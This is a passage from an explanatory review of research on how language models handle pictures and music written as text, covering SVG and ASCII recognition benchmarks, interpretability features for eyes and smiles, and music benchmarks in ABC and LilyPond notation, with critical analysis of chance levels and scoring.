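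A harder test removed most of these clues. Qiu and colleagues converted 1,000 handwritten-style digits into SVG and asked models which digit each program draws. The paths trace the edges of thick pen strokes, so a 1 is a long thin loop that has to be told apart from a 0 by its proportions. The drawings have no separate parts or telling colours. Llama 3 70B scored 10.0 per cent, GPT-3.5 10.2 and GPT-4o 13.0, where chance is 10. People recognise the rendered digits easily. The models of 2024 could evidently work out a whole from recognisable parts, but could not recover a shape from its outline alone.

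Training on examples helped somewhat. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the pictures drawn by tens of thousands of SVG programs, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the programs and descriptions. Its SVG score rose from 46.5 to 50.3 with 25,000 examples and to 51.4 with 55,000, well short of the 70B version without this training. The gain is also weak evidence about learning from text alone, because GPT-4o could see the pictures it described.

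Text-only models that write out their reasoning do considerably better. In *SVGenius*, Chen and colleagues asked perceptual questions about the colour, shape, position and number of an icon's parts, and semantic questions about what the icon means or is used for.

| Model | Training data | Perceptual: easy / medium / hard | Semantic: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Text | 67.7 / 38.5 / 24.4 | 50.5 / 47.4 / 51.1 |
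| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 74.2 / 55.1 / 44.4 | 74.2 / 71.8 / 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 82.7 / 35.5 / 42.2 | 67.9 / 56.6 / 64.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text and images | 80.3 / 47.4 / 33.3 | 77.8 / 65.8 / 71.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 performs about as well as both multimodal models, so a model can get this far without training on images. However, the scores on hard icons are consistent with a set of only 45 questions, where a ten-point gap would be four or five answers. Claude could usually say what a hard icon was for but did little better than chance on questions about its visible properties, which is odd because someone looking at the icon would find those questions easier. Claude may therefore be inferring the subject from a few suggestive parts, without anything like a complete picture.

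More recent models seem to have a similar weakness. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which accept images, on a wide range of design tasks, including questions about SVG code. Across all the tasks, they found that the models could understand the general meaning of a design but had much more difficulty with precise spatial work.

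### Pictures made of typed characters

ASCII art arranges letters and punctuation marks into a picture. It needs no drawing language, but it has a difficulty of its own:

```
+---+
|   |
+---+
```

The left edge of this box is a continuous line on the screen, but in the string that a model receives, it is the 1st, 7th and 13th characters, counting line breaks. Tokenization makes the line even harder to recognize. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) explains that the token containing a vertical bar depends on the characters next to it, so a straight vertical line can reach the model as a series of different tokens.

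*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,526 ASCII drawings by human artists, removed any words, and gave four options for what each one showed. People averaged 98 per cent. Among text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 35.9, Qwen2.5-72B 33.2 and Llama 3.1 405B 32.3, against a chance level of 25. GPT-5 scored 55.9 from the characters and 87.8 when it received the same drawings as images, so its difficulty with the text version can't have come from not knowing what the objects look like.

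Models given the drawings as text did best on small ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that a few adjacent characters can be enough to identify a small dog, whereas a large drawing spreads its features over many lines. Their training experiment fits this explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on drawings and answers alone didn't help. Training it on GPT-5's written analyses of the drawings raised its score from 28.3 to 35.7, but they think it mainly learned to recognise fragments and combine them. Some of those fragments were probably familiar, since language models' training text includes ASCII art, as *ASCIIBench* (2025) notes.

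Reading a picture can be easier for a model than drawing one. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models either draw a grid of up to eight labelled objects from a description or describe a given grid. Llama 3 70B got 43.9 per cent of the relations right when drawing and 57.4 per cent when describing, and Qwen3-235B got 46.0 and 59.7 per cent. But the labels remove the hardest part of reading, because a model that is given the objects' names only has to compare their positions. To draw the grid, it has to satisfy every stated relation at once.

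Practice at drawing the grids also helped with other tasks. Afterwards, Qwen3-30B correctly answered 82.2 per cent of spatial questions from descriptions alone, without drawing anything, up from 75.0 per cent. Practice at describing grids didn't improve its score (73.7 per cent). This suggests that models learn something about space from building layouts that they don't learn from reading finished ones.

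### Imagining shapes from instructions

Psychologists pose a version of this problem entirely in words. A person imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a J to the bottom, and says what the result looks like. The answer is an umbrella. Many psychologists have thought such tasks require a mental picture, because the instructions don't contain the answer.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, took 12 items from a 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones. They gave all 60 items to language models as text and to 100 people as recordings. Raters judged on a five-point scale how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended result. The text-only Qwen 3 averaged 1.58, the lowest score of any model. People averaged 2.85, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. The image-trained Qwen 3 VL averaged 1.99, but its lead over Qwen 3 was not statistically significant.

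GPT-5 and Gemini can solve these problems by producing text, but both models accept images, so their success doesn't show that a model trained only on text could do the same. McCarty and Morales leave open whether such models reason purely in propositions, use visual knowledge that training has put into a language-like form, or build something like internal pictures. Two results favour the first two possibilities. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when it did only minimal reasoning before answering. When OpenAI's o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, although errors by the image generator may explain the drop.

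Some of the human evidence also supports this. The one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the 100. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) separates imagery of how objects look from spatial imagery, which covers where things are and how they move. It describes standard language models as good at reasoning with symbols but poor at spatial imagery. The umbrella problem needs both kinds of knowledge, the shape of a J and where to attach it, so a low score doesn't show which one the model lacked.

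### Features for eyes and mouths

Tarng and colleagues found Claude's smile and eye features using dictionary learning, which Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* describes as a method for finding how a network represents separate concepts. The method learns a very long list of features and rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers work out what each one stands for by looking at where it becomes active.

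Tarng and colleagues had Claude draw smiling faces in SVG and ASCII, and removed every comment that might identify a face or its parts. In Claude Haiku 3.5 they found a feature that was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing. It was also active on prose about eyes in several languages, so they interpreted it as a feature for eyes and not for, say, small circles.

In ASCII art as well as in SVG, the feature activates on an eye only when a head comes before it. An `@` sign on its own doesn't activate it, but one that follows the first two lines of an ASCII head does. Moving the eyes to the top of the file, ahead of the face, made the activity disappear. Some of this is unavoidable because the network processes text from left to right. Its hidden state at a circle can't reflect a head that appears later, even though the rendered picture may be the same.

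In a drawing of a dog, a mouth feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most active on the curve that formed the left side of the muzzle. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the four circles for the eyes, the feature responded most to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that could pass for a mouth. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose activated no nose feature until the researchers moved its code after the code for the eyes.

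The model clearly does more than label each line in isolation, but it is less clear that it tracks positions on the canvas. It could be using a rule about the order of code, such as that a mouth follows the eyes, which would explain much of what happened with the collar. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether closeness in the code or in the picture matters. One way to test this would be to keep the lines in order and change only the coordinates, so that the eyes ended up outside the head. If the eye feature stayed fully active, it would be responding to the order of the code rather than to the picture.

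Turning down the smile feature made the drawn face frown. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. When Tarng and colleagues turned the feature down half as far, the mouth became a straight line. Turning up a feature for cats added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and turning up a different feature added wrinkles, all in the simple style of the original face.

The smile feature normally makes the word "smile" more likely to come next. The SVG code didn't contain that word, so the feature must have influenced the coordinates of a curve. Features that make a particular word more likely worked better for steering than those that respond to a concept in the input. Recognising a mouth and drawing one may therefore rely on partly different mechanisms, which would help to explain why models that draw well can struggle to work out what a picture shows from its code.

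### What training on images adds

Both Claude models accept images, so their eye and mouth features may come partly from training on pictures. Researchers could test this by comparing a text-only model with a copy trained further on images. This comparison is possible with some open models but not with Anthropic's.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, made this comparison with two pairs of models, Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo with Pixtral. They generated Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, shuffled the lines, and asked the models how many of each shape there were. Both shapes have four sides, so to tell them apart a model has to work out which lines meet and then estimate the angles.

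The image-trained models did well when they received the picture. Given the code instead, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, and both did much worse than the image-trained models had with the picture. Examples and written reasoning helped the models count the total number of shapes but not tell the two kinds apart. In a similar comparison in *ASCIIEval*, where the models received only the characters, Qwen2.5-32B scored 31.7 and its image-trained relative scored 29.8.

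Singh and colleagues also trained probes to read the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the hidden states, and used a network with random weights as a control. The probes did clearly better on the trained models than on the control, and about equally well on the text-only and image-trained models. Text training had given the models some information about the shapes, and image training had added nothing measurable. This makes it more plausible that Claude's eye and mouth features could also arise from text, but doesn't establish it. The developers of Qwen and Mistral added images to finished language models, and a model that learns from text and images together might develop differently. The number of rectangles is also very different from a concept like "eye".

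The models could have got more out of the code than they did. Singh and colleagues took two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave one the picture and the other only the code, and trained the second to reproduce the first one's hidden states just before the answer. The penalty was

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{code}}^{(\ell)} - \hat{h}_{\text{picture}}^{(\ell)} \right\rVert^2,$$

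where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of each hidden state, and the hats mean that the hidden states have been scaled to the same overall size. The training never mentioned counting and used at most four shapes per picture. Afterwards the model counted better from code, even with up to eight shapes, though the gains were modest when the prompt included examples. This method relies on pictures, so it can't show what text alone would teach. But it does show that a network of this size can extract more of the picture from the code than its ordinary training had led it to.

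## Composing music as text

Sharma and colleagues estimated what language models have learned about pictures by training a vision network on the models' drawings. Shin and Kaneko applied the same idea to music. They had GPT-4 write thousands of short pieces, trained a small network only on these pieces, and tested whether it could recognise the genre and style of music written by people. If it can, GPT-4's pieces must contain some of the features that distinguish genres and styles.

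### GPT-4's pieces as training data

Each prompt specified a song's genre (one of 13), style (one of 25) and a random mood, such as happy or mysterious. GPT-4 wrote the songs in JSON, a text format for structured data, listing the notes as tuples in separate tracks for melody, chords, bass and drums. It produced 50 pieces for each of the 325 combinations of genre and style, or 16,250 in total, with an average of 48 notes each.

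Shin and Kaneko fixed the tempo at 120 beats per minute and the metre at 4/4, and allowed only three note lengths and three drums. They describe the pieces as eight bars long, but they limited start times to 7,680 ticks, which is only four bars at 480 ticks to a quarter note. Some combinations of styles were strange, such as jazz in the manner of death metal. They acknowledge that these limits suit many genres poorly and may hide some of what GPT-4 can do.

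The network was convolutional, as is common in image recognition. It received each piece as a set of grids showing which pitches sound when, and learned to predict the genre and style named in the prompt. Shin and Kaneko then tested it on MIDI files of existing songs from two public collections. They also converted MIDI files of songs like these to JSON and asked GPT-4 directly for the genre or style. For comparison, they list specialised systems that other researchers had trained on real music, including *PiRhDy* (2020) and *MusicBERT* (2021).

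| Method | Genre (F1) | Style (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level, according to Shin and Kaneko | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Asking GPT-4 directly | 0.150 | 0.108 |
| Network trained on GPT-4's pieces | 0.453 | 0.352 |
| *PiRhDy* | 0.668 | 0.471 |
| *MusicBERT* | 0.784 | 0.645 |

The network seems to do far better than chance on both tasks, but the chance levels in the table assume that every label is equally common. The F1 score for a genre combines precision $P$ (how many of the files given that label deserve it) with recall $R$ (how many of the genre's files the network finds):

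$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Shin and Kaneko average these scores in proportion to how common each genre is. According to Ferraro and Lemström (2019), in *On large-scale genre classification in symbolically encoded music*, 21,024 of the 34,867 genre labels in the collection are Pop/Rock, or 60.3 per cent. A program that always answered "Pop/Rock" would have a precision of 0.603 and a recall of 1 for that genre, and would score zero on the rest. If the test files have the same proportions, its weighted score is

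$$0.603 \times \frac{2 \times 0.603 \times 1}{0.603 + 1} \approx 0.454,$$

which is practically the network's score. The network probably wasn't doing this, since it had trained on equal numbers of every genre and couldn't have learned that Pop/Rock is the most common. Still, a score that a constant answer can match is poor evidence that it recognised genres.

The style result is much stronger. The most common style makes up only 17 per cent of the labels, so always choosing it would score about 0.05, while the network scored 0.352. GPT-4's pieces evidently contain information about style that carries over to real songs. That information may be simple, since a network might classify style fairly well from the number of notes in a bar or how busy the drums are. Retraining the network on copies of the pieces with shuffled pitches would show how much melody and harmony contribute.

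The gap between this network and *MusicBERT* is harder to interpret. *MusicBERT* and *PiRhDy* were trained on other files from the same collections, could give a file several labels, and used a different average of F1. Shin and Kaneko also did not train their own network on music written by people, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from GPT-4's pieces rather than the simple network. They leave this to future work.

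### Asking GPT-4 for the genre

GPT-4's own answers scored much lower than those of the network trained on its pieces. Shin and Kaneko think this supports the idea that language models mainly model token sequences, and that pattern matching explains their abilities better than musical comprehension does. But everything the network learned about style came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 must have contained that information in some form, even if direct questions didn't bring it out.

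The marking may explain much of GPT-4's low score. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the collection's label, and only the network was given the list of labels to choose from. Shin and Kaneko print an example in which GPT-4 classified a piece as "Pop / Folk", which wouldn't match either Pop/Rock or Folk. They acknowledge that this penalises reasonable answers. Giving GPT-4 the list too would have made the comparison fairer. Even then, it might have been worse at recognising music than at writing it, as the early models were with drawings.

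Shin and Kaneko's example contradicts their suggestion that GPT-4 had no prior exposure to music theory or the conventions of MIDI. GPT-4 identified the chords C, F, G and C as a I–IV–V–I progression, a music theory term, and drum notes 35, 38 and 42 as a kick, a snare and a hi-hat. Those numbers are arbitrary, so it must have learned them from text about MIDI. As far as anyone knows, though, GPT-4 had no training devoted to music.

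In the same answer, GPT-4 wrongly inferred a fast tempo from drum hits 240 ticks apart. Ticks measure fractions of a beat and don't determine how long a beat lasts. In this case at least, GPT-4 handled MIDI's vocabulary better than the way the format represents time.

### Continuing a melody

Shin and Kaneko also trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to continue melodies from GPT-4's pieces. In the test, it received a phrase from a real melody and ranked 50 possible continuations, only one of which was right. Its mean average precision (here, the average of 1/rank for the right answer) was 0.153, compared with 0.971 for *PiRhDy* and 0.985 for *MusicBERT*.

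Shin and Kaneko give the chance level as 0.078, but for one right answer in 50 it works out at 0.090:

$$\frac{1}{50}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{50}\right) \approx 0.090.$$

The transformer still beat chance, ranking the right phrase first 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. However, melodies usually stay in roughly the same pitch range from one phrase to the next. If the wrong answers came from other songs, the transformer could have scored about this well by favouring nearby pitches, even if it had learned little about how melodies develop. The melody test therefore adds little evidence beyond the style result.

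### Following several musical rules

Whether a bar is full can be checked objectively, while genre labels are vague enough for people to disagree about them. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) used objective rules to build MusicConstraintBench, a set of 2,180 requests for a single-line tune in ABC notation. Each request includes one or more of eight requirements. For example, a request might ask for a tune in D minor and 6/8 time that ends on a particular note.

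A program checks the results. It first rejects anything it can't parse, as well as tunes with chords, repeat signs, fewer than eight notes or fewer than four bars. Then it tests the requirements:

- For metre, it adds up the note lengths in every bar.
- For form, it divides a 16-bar tune into four equal sections and compares them note by note. In an AABA tune, the first, second and fourth sections must be identical and the third must differ.
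- For key, the header must name the right key and the notes must fit it or its relative major or minor. Checking the header alone would let a model write `K:G` above music in another key.

The check for key is the least certain of these. It agreed with the published key on 89 per cent of 400 traditional Irish tunes. Liu and Tang tested the other checks on tunes whose properties they knew, and every result was correct.

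The text-only Llama 3.1 70B met 63.0 per cent of requests with one requirement but only 4.4 per cent of those with four. It rarely made errors in the notation. On a suite of requests with one to four requirements, 97.0 per cent of its tunes passed the first check, but only 38.0 per cent met every requirement. The table shows how often models met each requirement across the whole benchmark, whether it appeared alone or combined with others.

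| Requirement | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Qwen3-4B, original (%) | Qwen3-4B, after reward training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 71.9 | 24.2 | 73.5 |
| Last note | 83.7 | 27.8 | 79.6 |
| Pitch range | 67.1 | 29.3 | 86.7 |
| Largest leap between notes | 64.0 | 33.6 | 85.3 |
| Permitted note lengths | 60.8 | 33.2 | 92.8 |
| Metre, with every bar full | 23.4 | 10.9 | 82.0 |
| Number of bars | 9.7 | 1.6 | 65.7 |
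| Form | 11.7 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Llama usually gets the key and last note right but is bad at anything that involves counting. In one of its tunes in 3/4, every bar is only half full, as it would be with three eighth notes in place of three quarter notes. Such an error can also make the tune fail the length requirement, because the program requires the first and last bars to be full.

These weaknesses account for most of the low score on four requirements. Multiplying Llama's success rates for each possible set of four gives an average of about 4 or 5 per cent, close to the observed 4.4. This gives little sign that combining rules adds a separate difficulty, although the rates come partly from combined requests and would already reflect some of any such difficulty. The prompt also told the models to output only the tune, so they could not count in writing first. The scores therefore measure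 what Llama can keep track of while composing, which is closer to testing for a world model than asking how many beats fill a bar would be.

### Training with automatic checks

Liu and Tang used the checking program to train the small text-only model Qwen3-4B, a method they call MusicRLVR. The model wrote eight tunes for each request, and the training procedure compared their rewards with one another, much as Chen and colleagues had done with drawings. For a request with $k$ requirements, the reward was

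$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program rejects the tune,} \\ 0.7 \times \dfrac{m}{k} + 0.3 \times A & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the number of requirements the tune meets and $A$ is 1 if it meets them all and 0 if not. A tune that meets two of three requirements earns 0.47, and one that meets all three earns 1. For form, the procedure also gives credit for each repeated bar in the right place.

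Partial credit matters because the procedure can learn only from differences within a group. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight tunes scored the same in 55 per cent of groups early in training, which usually left nothing to learn from. Partial credit reduced that share to 31 per cent.

After 300 updates, the model met every requirement in about 80 per cent of the mixed requests, up from 16.0 per cent. (Liu and Tang report 79.7 per cent in their abstract but 80.7 in their main results, which give 79.7 for the all-or-nothing version.) This training included no example tunes. For the drawings, an image network supplied the reward and passed on some of its knowledge of pictures. Here the only new information was whether a tune obeyed rules that a short program can check, so the trained model is still good evidence of what is possible without sound.

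### Knowledge drawn out or newly taught

Part of the improvement came from better formatting. The program had rejected almost half of the original model's tunes for the mixed requests before checking any musical requirement. Of the 51.3 per cent it accepted, about 31 per cent were fully correct, roughly double the overall score.

The original model could also fulfil more requests than its first attempts suggested. When it wrote 64 tunes per request, at least one was correct for 63.7 per cent of the mixed requests. Liu and Tang then fine-tuned the model on its own correct tunes. Its score rose to 54.3 per cent, a gain of about three fifths of the full improvement. This is good evidence that the model already had much of the ability and that the training made it more reliable.

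Results on harder requests suggest that training gave the model a new ability. On one suite of requests with four requirements each, the original model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on only 5.0 per cent of requests. The trained model succeeded on 57.5 per cent at the first attempt, though it had never trained on more than three requirements at once. It improved most in counting, where the original model had been weakest.

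The trained model had learned more than a set of bar patterns. Its training requests used only 2/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 6/8, but it succeeded on 28.7 per cent of requests for other metres, such as 5/4 and 9/8. The original model had failed all of these. The requests often included other requirements, so the figure probably understates how well the trained model handled the metre.

The model was still sensitive to wording. When Liu and Tang rephrased 400 requests without changing the requirements, its score fell from 90.0 to 77.7 per cent. Translating the mixed requests into Chinese lowered it from 80.7 to 55.3 per cent. Familiar prompts also raised the mixed score, since 201 of the 300 requests had appeared in training, though without answers. On another suite, where every request combined at least two requirements that had never appeared together in training, the model scored 59.5 per cent, up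 from 4.0.

The most plausible reading is that Qwen3-4B already knew a fair amount about notation and keys, and that the reward taught it to keep count while writing. That makes it better at tracking the state of a tune, but not necessarily at composing. One tune that passes all its checks repeats these three bars:

```
B2 B2 AG | E2 E2 DE | F2 F2 ED |
```

The tune breaks off partway through the third repetition because the request was for eight bars. Every bar is full and the last note is the required E, but the ending doesn't sound like the close of a phrase. Liu and Tang warn against treating a score for following instructions as a measure of musical quality.

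### Fine-tuning on scores

Developers more often adapt a language model to music by continuing its training on existing scores. Liu and Tang compared this approach with their reward training by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 12,890 examples based on traditional Irish tunes. Its score on the mixed requests rose to 47.7 per cent. The fine-tuned model was better than the reward-trained one at writing the right number of bars (81.9 against 65.7 per cent) but much worse at ending on the requested note (33.3 against 79.6). It may have learned the usual patterns of Irish tunes without learning to depart from them on request. Adding reward training afterwards raised its score only to 57.7 per cent, well below that of the model that had only reward training.

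Fine-tuning helps a model predict notation. In *How Far Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?*, Kumar, Karystinaios and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on music in ABC notation and on questions about music. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model's perplexity fell from 28.2 to 9.3 on short ABC tunes, and from 9.0 to 3.7 on short excerpts from a more varied collection.

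The music didn't consistently improve along with the predictions. Kumar and colleagues also compared whole generated pieces with real ones, using a distance that is smaller when the two sets are more alike. Training on short pieces reduced the distance from 467 to 265 for the ABC tunes but increased it from 320 to 350 for the varied collection. Some of the improvement in prediction may therefore come from learning what the files look like. The distance is also only a rough guide to how music sounds to people.

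The training also damaged the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent, fell from 59 to 29 per cent. *ChatMusician*, which had much more musical training, scored 24 per cent, but Liu and Tang's reward training left results on a similar exam almost unchanged. Fine-tuning a language model on musical scores can therefore weaken its other knowledge, at least when the training contains little else.

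Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is Symbolic Music a Specific Language?* that models need specialised training for music, beyond ordinary language modelling. Their method teaches models to develop a melodic idea into a structured section, and it improved structural coherence by 47.8 per cent over standard fine-tuning. This supports their claim that the training method matters, but it isn't evidence against using language models for music, because their method also starts from a language model.

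### Longer pieces by current models

Without any extra training, stronger models can write pieces far longer than GPT-4's. Xu (2026), in *Libretto*, had Claude Opus 4.8 compose pieces of around 100 bars for several instruments, in a notation that gives every note's position in the bar. A bar of 3/4 with three rising quarter notes looks like this:

```
G4@1>4 A4@5>4 B4@9>4
```

The number after `@` is the starting position in sixteenth notes, and the number after `>` is the length. Unlike ABC, this notation doesn't require adding up note lengths to find where a note starts, but it uses about three and a half times as many characters.

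Xu compared each piece with 314 real songs on 29 measures of rhythm, harmony, melody and form. A piece failed if it was extreme on too many of these measures, didn't fit its genre or copied too much. Claude's first attempts passed in 10 of 16 cases, and 15 passed after up to two revisions guided by feedback, for example that the texture was too sparse. Real examples also helped Claude, which passed in 6 of 8 cases with them and 2 of 8 without. Filling a gap in an existing song was harder. Of 51 first attempts, 6 passed, and 20 passed after revision.

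Claude also accepts images, so its pieces can't show what a model could learn from text alone. It is also unclear how much the comments helped, because Xu kept the best of several attempts and didn't compare it with the best of the same number of fresh attempts. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison in their drawing experiment, and revision still gave better results.

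## Analysing written music

Llama 3.1 70B rarely filled every bar of the tunes it wrote for Liu and Tang. It may have been unable to recognise when a bar was full, or to keep count while also choosing notes. Questions about finished music help to separate these explanations because the model only has to analyse notes that are already there.

### From syntax to style

*ABC-Eval* (2025) has 1,086 questions about music in ABC notation, divided into ten tasks. The easiest are about syntax, such as how many bars a tune has or what metre its header gives. Questions about structure require a model to relate bars to one another. Questions about style require it to identify the composer, genre or emotion from the notes, choosing from four options. The paper tests seven models. The two from DeepSeek are text-only, while the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models also accept images. All scores are in per cent.

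| Task | Guessing | DeepSeek-chat | DeepSeek-reasoner | GPT-5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bars | near 0 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 30.0–99.0 |
| Find the key, metre or note length in the header | 25 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 98.3–100 |
| Infer a header line that the test has hidden | 25 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 63.3–95.0 |
| Choose the next bar | 25 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 50.4 | 26.9–50.4 |
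| Put shuffled bars in order | 50 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 44.9–59.7 |
| List the bars with errors (F1) | – | 6.3 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 6.3–27.2 |
| Choose the title | 25 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 23.3–40.0 |
| Choose the composer | 25 | 30.2 | 36.5 | 30.2 | 20.8–36.5 |
| Choose the genre | 25 | 22.7 | 34.8 | 30.3 | 22.7–34.8 |
| Choose the emotion | 25 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 21.7–34.2 |

Counting bars takes hardly any musical knowledge, since ABC notation marks the end of each bar with a vertical line, yet DeepSeek-chat scored only 30 per cent. *ABC-Eval* attributes this to sensitivity to the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for the answer alone, so DeepSeek-chat had to give the number straight away, whereas DeepSeek-reasoner writes out its reasoning first. The chat model's hidden states apparently don't hold a reliable count of bars, even if a similar model can count them in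 writing.

The best evidence of structural knowledge comes from the questions with a hidden header line. A model can recover the metre by adding up the note lengths in a bar. The key is harder to recover, because ABC leaves out any sharps or flats that the key signature supplies, so a tune in G major and one in D major may both be written in plain letters. DeepSeek-chat still got 78 per cent of these questions right without written reasoning. A simple rule could explain some of its correct answers, though, since folk tunes often end on the note that names their key.

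Choosing the next bar is harder because the wrong options come from later in the same tune, so a model can't eliminate them by key or metre. Folk tunes are also repetitive, so a wrong option may sometimes be as plausible as the right one. For the shuffled bars, the benchmark scores how closely the model's order matches the correct one on a scale where a random order averages 50, so even GPT-5's 59.7 is not much better than guessing.

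Most scores for style are close to chance. DeepSeek-reasoner did a little better, identifying 35 of 96 composers and 46 of 132 genres, where guessing would be expected to get 24 and 33. Strict marking may have lowered GPT-4's genre score in Shin and Kaneko's study, but it isn't an issue here because each question had four fixed options. However, software had transcribed the music for these questions from MIDI files into sheet music, and transcription errors could have obscured the style.

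### Finding a faulty bar

One bar of this tune has the wrong length:

```
M:4/4
L:1/8
K:G
G2 B2 d2 B2 | c2 A2 F2 A2 | B2 G A B2 | A2 F2 G4 |
```

A 4/4 bar holds eight eighth notes. The four bars add up to

$$2+2+2+2=8, \qquad 2+2+2+2=8, \qquad 2+1+1+2=6, \qquad 2+2+4=8,$$

so the error is in bar 3. Counting notes would give the wrong answer. Bar 3 has four notes, like the two bars before it, and the bar that looks different is bar 4, which is correct.

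In the benchmark, each tune contains several errors, and the model has to list every bar that has one. The errors include bars of the wrong length, impossible header entries (such as a metre of 6/7), notes that don't exist, melodic leaps of more than a tenth, and sharps or flats outside the key.

GPT-5's F1 score of 24.1 is very low for this task. If three bars of a 16-bar tune are faulty, an answer that lists all 16 has a precision of 3/16 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 32 on the same scale. So a model that can usually count the bars of a tune may still be unable to check their contents. However, the published scores combine all five kinds of error, so they don't show how often the models got the addition wrong. Some of the planted errors are also debatable, since a large leap is unusual but not against the rules.

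### A benchmark with nearly the opposite result

LilyPond is a music notation that looks more like programming code than ABC does. Three rising quarter notes in 3/4 look like this:

```
\time 3/4 g'4 a' b' |
```

The 4 after the first note means a quarter note and applies until another number replaces it. *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (Spanio, Torabi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ten tasks to this notation and gave them to four text-only models. Phi-4 is a general-purpose model, and the other three specialise in programming. The last row shows how often LilyPond could produce sheet music from what the models wrote.

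| Task | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder | Codestral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bars | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Find the key, metre or note length | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Infer a hidden key, metre or note length | 65.0 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| Choose the next bar | 52.1 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Put shuffled bars in order | 54.5 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 50.3 |
| List the bars with errors (F1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
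| Choose the title | 90.3 | 93.5 | 67.7 | 83.9 |
| Choose the composer | 87.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the genre | 93.9 | 95.5 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Choose the emotion | 28.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| *Own music compiles* | 71.1 | 69.0 | 48.6 | 79.3 |

These models can hardly ever count the bars, but they seem to be excellent judges of composer and genre. One likely reason is that the answers were in the files. Most of the music came from Mutopia, an online archive of scores that volunteers typeset in LilyPond. Mutopia asks them to include a header with entries such as these:

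```
\header {
  mutopiacomposer = "BachJS"
  style = "Baroque"
}
```

Spanio and colleagues gave the models raw LilyPond text. The documentation for the benchmark's code, CSCPadova's *LilyBench*, lists a component that hides the key, metre and note length and another that extracts the title, but none that removes the composer or style. If those lines stayed in, the models could have answered from them without using the notes.

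The emotion scores fit this explanation. That music came from MIDI files, which have no Mutopia header, and most of the scores were close to chance or below it. DeepSeek-Coder's 41.7 may reflect some information from the notes. The four options combine positive or negative feeling with high or low energy, and DeepSeek-Coder mostly chose between the two positive ones. If all four were equally common, a model that did this and always got the energy right would score 50. DeepSeek-Coder might infer energy from the number of notes.

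Mutopia also covers several centuries of music, which may make its composers easier to tell apart than those in *ABC-Eval*. Rerunning the test without the headers would show how much the models get from the notes.

The bar counts are easier to explain. The models could write at most 20 tokens, enough for a number but not for counting step by step. Some scores were up to 1,508 bars long, while *ABC-Eval* took its bar counts from a collection of Irish tunes. The code also finds bars by splitting the text at vertical lines, so in music for several instruments it may count the same bar more than once. The models were typically off by 37 to 56 bars and tended to answer 16, 24, 32 or 40 whatever the score. Those are common lengths for a tune or section, so the models were probably guessing based on typical lengths.

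Letting the models write more might not have helped all four. *Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with and without written reasoning on music theory problems that require some calculation. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 25.6 to 36.7 per cent but lowered the score of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, from 31.6 to 17.3 per cent.

### Writing LilyPond that compiles

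Spanio and colleagues also asked the models to write Baroque music to 200 descriptions. Codestral's music compiled most often, yet it averaged lowest on the questions, at 47.4 per cent over the eight tasks that used Mutopia scores. Part of the problem was the format of its answers. It never gave a valid option number on the emotion questions, which aren't in that average, and its 8.3 per cent on hidden header lines is also far below chance. Without the hidden-line task, its average rises to 53.0, still below DeepSeek-Coder's 57.5. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a model that can write valid notation evidently can't always answer questions about it.

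Giving the models three real Baroque examples made their files look more Baroque, but only 20 to 45 per cent compiled. With three simple handwritten examples in A minor, at least 97 per cent compiled, but the files looked much less Baroque. The models seem to have imitated the examples, including their difficulty.

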